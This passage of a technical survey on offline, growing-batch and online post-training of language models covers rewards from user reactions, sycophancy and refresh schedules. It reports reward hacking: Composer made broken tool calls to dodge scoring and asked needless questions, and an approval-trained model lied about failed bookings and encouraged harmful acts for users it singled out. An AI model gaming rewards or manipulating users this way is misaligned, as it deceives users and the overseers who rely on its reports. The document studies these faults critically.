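Another of their experiments suggests why this matters. The team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns. Training on an old model's conversations probably teaches the policy some of that model's style in the same way. Users' interests may also have changed between versions, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

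A loop run on conversations should therefore refresh the histories as well as the answers. Cleaning the histories also helps. After the team removed overused phrases and broken formatting from its fine-tuning data and prompts, repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

### Users' reactions as rewards

User reactions cost nothing to collect, but they are sparse and often depend on things other than the answer's quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but the score became a less reliable predictor once models were trained to increase it.

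The team then added this score to its helpfulness and safety rewards, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Training used repeated best-of-4 selection with a KL penalty.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily optimised model sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn, and both optimised models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Safety scores also fell. The 28% gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages, which seems too small to justify a 16% drop in helpfulness.

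CharacterFlywheel reports similar faults in its own models of user behaviour. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups scored long answers above clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between some uses, such as romantic role-play, and others, so a model could predict reactions from the type of use alone. It could also base its predictions on signs of a user's good mood in earlier turns. After V12, CharacterFlywheel used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only as extra scores for ranking sampled answers.

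Coding tools have a more direct signal, because a programmer either uses the suggested code or doesn't. The code editor Cursor has built two loops on this. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

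$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

What Cursor calls online reinforcement learning is a growing-batch loop, because the policy stays fixed while users generate the data. The rounds are very short, since deploying a checkpoint and collecting the next batch takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

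The second loop trains Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they produce a new checkpoint as often as every five hours and test each one for regressions before release. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to avoid being scored:

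- The team at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Counting those examples as failures fixed this.
- The agent received no penalty for code that it did not write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The team noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

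Meta's thumbs-up model scored clarifying questions too low, and Cursor's reward scored them too high. Both errors came from how the reward treated a turn that produced no final result, so it is worth checking before training starts how a reward scores silence, questions, errors and early endings.

| Loop | Time between versions | Fault that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | None reported |
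| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | Broken tool calls, needless questions |
| CharacterFlywheel | 3 to 6 weeks | Over-optimisation in V12 |

Short rounds keep the data close to on-policy and let a team fix a fault within hours. But they leave little time for human review, and a fault that takes weeks to appear will have passed through dozens of checkpoints.

### Engagement and what people want on reflection

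The strongest criticism of these loops is that they may train models toward the wrong goal. People may return to a chatbot, or give it a thumbs-up, for answers they would not endorse after thinking about them. More engagement would then not show that the model had become better for them.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

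The A/B test did not reveal the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the version felt off, but the company released it anyway. After public complaints, OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

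Data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude gives more direct evidence of the gap between immediate and considered approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In some, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, some saying "It wasn't me". The models detected such cases in only 0.018% of conversations, but most people who regret a message probably never tell the chatbot.

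The same research found that conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-ups than average. Most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still believed it, so no one could have detected the problem from their ratings.

Heavy use is also a doubtful sign of benefit. In research with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was correlated with worse outcomes for users. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. Still, a rise in depth is not enough evidence of benefit on its own.

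Engagement is still partly a sign of value, since people also return to things that are useful or fun, and for an entertainment product that is much of the point. The CharacterFlywheel results show that users chatted more with the later models, but not whether they were glad they had.

### What optimising for approval can teach a model

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models as simulated users to test how bad this could get. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary safety training. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model, labelled them with simulated thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and trained on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs a label for each answer instead of a comparison between two answers.

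Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to say a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool's output. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it.

In a more realistic version of the therapy test, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. This would barely change the average rating across all users, and the small change would look like an improvement because the affected users gave better ratings.

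These experiments show what a model can learn from bad feedback, but they don't measure how often real users give it. The researchers wrote the scenarios to reward manipulation, and often stated explicitly in the therapy descriptions that a user was gullible. The effect persisted when they removed that cue. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

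### Do the safeguards work?

Meta's main safeguard is to make trained annotators the primary source of reward. This helps with crude faults, since an annotator comparing two answers has little reason to prefer the one with a needless goodbye. Williams and colleagues add that annotators are harder to manipulate individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, as some do in CharacterFlywheel.

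However, CharacterFlywheel's annotators chose the more *engaging* answer. Their judgements are less noisy than thumbs-ups but measure much the same thing, so they don't resolve the objection. Asking annotators a different question, such as which answer the user would be glad of a week later, would come closer to resolving it.

A strong main signal can also lose its influence when others are added. OpenAI believes the new signals weakened its main one. In the milder version of the experiments by Han and colleagues, hearts made up only 9% of the total reward weight, but the share of answers with "bye" still nearly tripled.

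CharacterFlywheel uses reactions only to rank sampled answers, which limits the optimization pressure on them but does not remove it. The model that learned to say goodbye was also trained by selecting the best of four samples. The pressure depends on how much weight the reactions get and for how many rounds.

Separate safety checks work for the harms they cover. Meta runs automatic classifiers on conversations and has testers try to provoke unsafe answers before each release. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Standard tests might not have been enough, because the manipulative models trained by Williams and colleagues often scored no worse than the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

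Stronger measures during training had mixed results. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy chats but improved the benchmark scores, which makes the problem harder to find. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the batch worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

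Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are the best safeguard, because people trying to get work done will not put up with a model that cheats. That is plausible for code, where a broken edit soon causes trouble, but much less convincing for flattery, which users may enjoy. The public noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery within days, after the A/B test had missed it, but only because it was so blatant. OpenAI then went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

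A team running such a loop should therefore test for manipulation on the loop's own conversations, where the learned behaviour is most likely to appear. It should report results separately for different uses and for the heaviest users. It should also ask a random sample of users, some days after a conversation, whether it helped them. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor do not report doing this follow-up in their accounts.

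Someone also needs the authority to stop a release even when the engagement figures are good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if the A/B test looks positive. That commitment will be hardest to keep under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

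## Choosing between offline, growing-batch and online training

The three regimes differ mainly in how many times the policy is updated before it generates new answers. Online training updates it once or a few times, while offline training never has it generate new answers. Growing-batch training falls between the two. At the high end, ReST policies took 2 million gradient steps on a single batch.

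In preference training, a second interval is how often people compare answers from the latest policy. A policy can generate new answers at every update while its reward model is trained only on comparisons from months ago. Papers use "offline" both when the answers are no longer updated and when the comparisons are no longer updated, so readers may need to check which case an experiment studied.

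| | Offline | Growing batch | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates between fresh samples | No refresh | Tens to many thousands | One, or a few |
| Generation cost | One batch at most | One batch per round | Continuous |
| Engineering | Ordinary fine-tuning | Separate jobs that exchange files | Generator, scorer and trainer run together |
| Inspecting the data | Before training | Before each round | Mostly afterwards |
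| Expected quality | Usually lowest | Close to online if refreshes are frequent | Usually highest |

### What reusing a batch saves

A published run on a 15-billion-parameter model gives a realistic estimate of how much compute generation and training take. Pardinas and colleagues split 64 H100 GPUs evenly between the two, and reached their chosen checkpoint after about 36 hours and 683,000 answers. That is about 6 GPU-seconds to generate each answer and 6 to train on it. Both figures are rough because they include idle time and the run dropped some answers before training.

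Suppose a team uses this model for iterative DPO, with 20,000 prompts, 16 answers to each, and training on only the best and worst. Writing the 320,000 answers takes 533 GPU-hours. One training pass over the 40,000 that the team keeps takes 67, so generation costs eight times as much as training. If the run needs 12 training passes in total, its cost depends on how many of them each batch supplies:

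| Passes per batch | Batches | Generation (GPU-hours) | Training (GPU-hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6,400 | 800 | 7,200 |
| 2 | 6 | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 12 | 1 | 533 | 800 | 1,333 |

Two passes, about the limit for ordinary DPO, cut the total by 44%. Going from four passes to twelve saves only another 1,067 hours, and that estimate is the least reliable, because twelve passes over one batch will not produce the same policy as one pass over each of twelve batches.

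The saving is this large only because the team discards most of the answers. GRPO trains on all 16, so generation and training each take 533 hours per pass, and reuse cannot cut the total by more than half. Refreshing less often without reusing answers does not reduce generation, because the policy still generates every answer once. It only lets the machines that generate answers run ahead of training.

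### Why offline training fell behind

By 2024, offline methods such as DPO took little compute and worked well enough to raise the question of whether anyone needed online training. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a controlled test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel four public comparison datasets. They trained the offline policy directly on those labels, and the online policy on answers it generated during training, scored by a smaller preference model trained on the same labels. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers.

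Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policies were better on all four datasets. It did so even though only the offline runs received a hyperparameter search.

The result is puzzling because a preference model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, so in principle both methods drew on the same information. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations, and none accounted for the gap on its own.

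| Possible explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online runs see more varied answers | Train offline on every answer from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on one chat dataset |
| The stored answers are too weak | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are poor judges of pairs | Compare judging accuracy with answer quality | Little correlation |
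| The pairwise loss is at fault | Train only on the preferred answers | Gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap shrank slowly |

The first two tests matter most for a growing-batch loop. Replaying the online answers in their original order reproduced the online run. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, but shuffling them thoroughly made the results worse. The policy learned little from even excellent answers if they came from a policy far ahead of it. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, as in the first round of a growing-batch loop. With the likelihood loss, training on the shuffled answers did about as well as online training, which is more evidence that this loss works with old data.

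The third explanation probably deserves more credit than it got. In the comparison of one-off and iterative DPO described earlier, Zhang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the separate preference model, which ranks new answers more accurately than the policy does. Tang and colleagues saw the same advantage in their preference models. They ruled out a different idea, that a policy which judges the old pairs better also writes better answers.

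They did not conclude that offline losses are bound to fail. They consider an offline method effectively online if its dataset is refreshed regularly. The remaining question is how often to refresh the dataset.

### How often to refresh

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and compared updating the generating model every 1, 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never. One task was maths with an automatic checker. The other was chat, with 1,000 real prompts and an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses. GPT-4o judged the chat results below.

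| Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| 1, with GRPO instead of DPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing every update. At 64 prompts per update, that is a batch of 6,400 prompts, which most people would call growing-batch training. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 updates scored 22 points higher than never refreshing, and refreshing every update added less than 2 more. The Arena-Hard results are harder to interpret because they depend on the judge. The policy trained with a refresh every 10 updates scored 7 points below the fully online one when GPT-4o was the judge, but less than 1 point below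 it when the judge was an older version of GPT-4.

The chat task also shows a risk of long intervals. With only 1,000 prompts, 100 updates pass over the whole set about three times, and training became too unstable to use. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the settings they had chosen for chat, so a lower learning rate might have kept training stable.

The maths comparison is also flawed, because DPO's reference model was updated along with the generator in the refreshed runs but stayed fixed in the offline run, which put the offline policy under a stricter penalty. In the chat task, the reference model stayed fixed in every run and the gap between refreshed and offline runs was even larger, so refreshing does help.

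However, growing-batch training may need several rounds to outperform offline training. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where each round used a third of the prompts, iterative DPO overtook one-off DPO only in the third round. Its average win rate was 41.2% after one round and 61.8% after two, against 63.3% for one-off DPO, so a team that stopped after two rounds would have concluded that offline training was better.

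The most informative 2026 comparison on preference data, by Asghari and colleagues, mainly varies how often simulated annotators see answers from a newer policy. In every version, even the one they call offline, the policy writes fresh answers during training. Shorter intervals help more, but they require more retraining in the growing-batch version. That version retrains the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, or about eight times for 200,000. The online version avoids this by updating both models in small steps, one after every 64 comparisons.

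Earlier online methods collapsed partway through this task. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with a small constant $\epsilon$ in the training signal for each answer:

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that the answer beats the other one in its pair. The constant strengthens every update that makes an answer more likely and weakens every update that makes one less likely. Its success fits the evidence that making answers less likely is the unstable part of training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling interval, because the online version also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, while the others used random pairs. In addition, the same model simulated the annotators and evaluated the final policies.

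There is also a theoretical argument for refreshing in batches. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a learner restricted to the starting policy's answers needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ measures how poorly those answers cover better policies. Batched on-policy DPO can reduce this overhead exponentially.

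### Fresh bad examples and less forgetting

The main argument for fully online training is that the rejected answers come from the current policy. Lowering an answer's probability is useful while the policy still gives that answer, but becomes risky once it has stopped. Fresh pairs also seem to prevent DPO from making preferred answers less likely. Tang and colleagues found that the stored preferred answers lost probability in all their runs, most sharply in the offline ones. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the usual remedy, an added likelihood term, in their online and semi-online maths runs. It made no difference, because the preferred answers had hardly lost any probability without it.

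Online training also appears to do less damage to skills outside the training task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured the average change in accuracy on others, including maths and safety. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Task trained | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
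|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed little in most settings. A basic policy gradient, without GRPO's advantage estimate, learned less but caused similarly little forgetting of other skills. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the limited forgetting to fresh data. Fine-tuning on a single batch of the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting. Regenerating the answers at the start of each epoch matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, with mild forgetting or none. This suggests that a growing-batch loop with rounds of one epoch captures most of the benefit of fresh data.

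*RL's Razor* (2025) suggests that training on fresh answers causes less forgetting because it moves the model less far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. This is true even of fine-tuning on only the correct fresh answers. Lambert quotes a very strong correlation between divergence and forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), but Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. Old skills therefore still need retesting when KL divergence is low.

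Models trained online may also forget less partly because they learn less. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on maths and tested them on general benchmarks. Each model lost fewer general points with GRPO than with fine-tuning, but also improved less in maths. Neither method was clearly better when measured by general points lost per point gained in maths. GRPO lost 3.2, 2.2 and 1.4 on the three models, and fine-tuning lost 1.6, 2.7 and 1.6.

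Fresh data also does not protect a skill that the reward doesn't measure. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained fully online on chat prompts alone, the MATH-500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together brought it to 57.3 and slightly improved the chat results. Most evidence that online training causes less forgetting comes from tasks with automatic checkers. For preference training, the mix of prompts may well matter more than how recently the answers were generated.

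### Why teams still use large rounds

Human labels arrive slowly. Anthropic's helpfulness project, described earlier, averaged about 4,400 comparisons a week from its newest policies. At that pace, updating after every 64 comparisons would give annotators a new policy every two and a half hours, day and night. Few annotation teams could keep up with that, though simulated annotators can. Within a round, the policy can still write new answers for the reward model to score.

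A growing batch also lets people read the data before the model trains on it, because the loop first saves the answers to a file. The 15-billion-parameter run produced about five answers a second, so the model could train on thousands of answers with a flawed reward before anyone read one. If a growing-batch round goes wrong, the team still has the previous policy and the exact data that caused the problem.

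Online systems need more engineering, and much of it is easy to get wrong. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, lists what its online stages depended on:

- passing the exact tokens from the generator to the trainer, instead of converting them to text and back;
- formatting conversations identically in every stage;
- a sandbox that stays up through long agent runs;
- for stable training, large batches and a record of which parts of the network handled each token during generation.

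Likelihood training on stored answers needs the consistent formatting but can do without most of the rest.

Running generation and training at the same time can change the mix of tasks in the training data. In the run by Pardinas and colleagues, tasks with quick answers finished first and took up too large a share. Function calling made up 20.5% of the first 2,928 answers, against a target of 10%, and logic puzzles made up 5.7%, against 15%. They had to add a sampler that continually corrected the mix. A growing-batch loop avoids this imbalance because it waits for the slow answers.

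For agents, each attempt can be so slow or expensive that some teams avoid online training. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent with DPO on about 21,000 stored pairs. A fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and a stronger model scores them. Each of the two best attempts is then paired with each of the two worst, giving four pairs. This amounts to a single round of growing-batch training, and the design would allow a second.

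### Where growing batches survive in current recipes

Many published recipes now put a growing-batch stage before, between or after online runs. The best-known example is the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek first fine-tuned a model on a small set of curated reasoning examples and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then sampled answers from the resulting model, used the best ones for another round of fine-tuning, and ran reinforcement learning again.

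*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for robots and other physical agents, follows the same pattern and explains why. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but extending that improvement to a large range of questions this way takes a lot of compute. The trained policy therefore wrote four chains of reasoning for each question in a much larger pool, and the team kept those whose final answers passed the check used in reinforcement learning. The team then trained a new model on them, starting from the clean pretraining checkpoint, and began the second online stage with that model.

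Developers can also use a stored batch to combine several models into one. *MintAct* (2026) did this to build a visual agent for phones, desktops and browsers. It first used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each type of task. The specialists then generated attempts, an AI judge kept the successful ones, and a general model trained on about 90,000 of them for one epoch. Each of the four task types supplied a quarter of the training mix, although the judge had accepted about 38,000 attempts on phones and only 7,000 on the web.

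*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains a weather-reporting agent on a filtered batch of attempts before reinforcement learning. The batch contains at most two correct attempts per question, chosen first for the fewest code errors, then for the fewest turns and then for brevity. The 4-billion-parameter model passed the filter on 31.7% of its attempts and the 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0%. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reverses this order by adding successful attempts from preliminary online runs to the fine-tuning data.

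In most of these recipes, a model learns the better behaviour in an online run, and the growing-batch stage transfers it to a clean model or extends it to more questions. The batch is then off-policy for the model that trains on it, which could cause forgetting. But Chen and colleagues tested something similar, fine-tuning on answers saved from an online run, and found that it also reduced forgetting.

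Some recipes skip this stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models and then training each in a single online run. Responses to every prompt in those runs could be checked automatically, so the team didn't need a reward model or new human labels.

The older form of the loop survives in training on human preferences. Meta's CharacterFlywheel collects new comparisons for every version and retrains on the growing set, with an online stage inside each cycle. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats preference training on refreshed data as a bridge between offline training and full reinforcement learning, and notes that it remains limited by what the model can already produce.

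### A decision table

These recommendations assume that the reward roughly matches what people want. If it does not, refreshing the answers more often only leads the policy to exploit the reward's errors sooner. The intervals are starting points for a small pilot.

| Situation | Sensible choice | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of comparisons and no means of scoring new answers | Offline DPO | Stop after one or two passes |
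| Comparisons so noisy that a reward model barely beats chance | Better labels before any loop | Repeated rounds amplify the noise |
| Human comparisons that take days or weeks | Growing batch for labels, with fresh answers inside each round if affordable | Retrain the reward model every round |
| A fast automatic checker and a team able to run online infrastructure | Online training | Log the mix of tasks and sample the data regularly |
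| The same checker without that infrastructure | New batch every 10 to 100 updates | Use enough prompts to avoid repeating them within a batch |
| Many answers generated for each one kept | Growing batch with two to four passes | Four passes suit likelihood training better than DPO |
| Slow or costly attempts, as with agents | Growing batch with few, large rounds | Plan for at least three before judging the method |
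| Other skills that must survive | Online training, or a new batch every epoch | Include prompts for those skills |
| Someone has to approve the training data | Growing batch | Read kept and rejected answers side by side |
| Several specialists to merge, or a clean model to rebuild | Filtered batch between or after online runs | Balance the tasks and retest the merged model |
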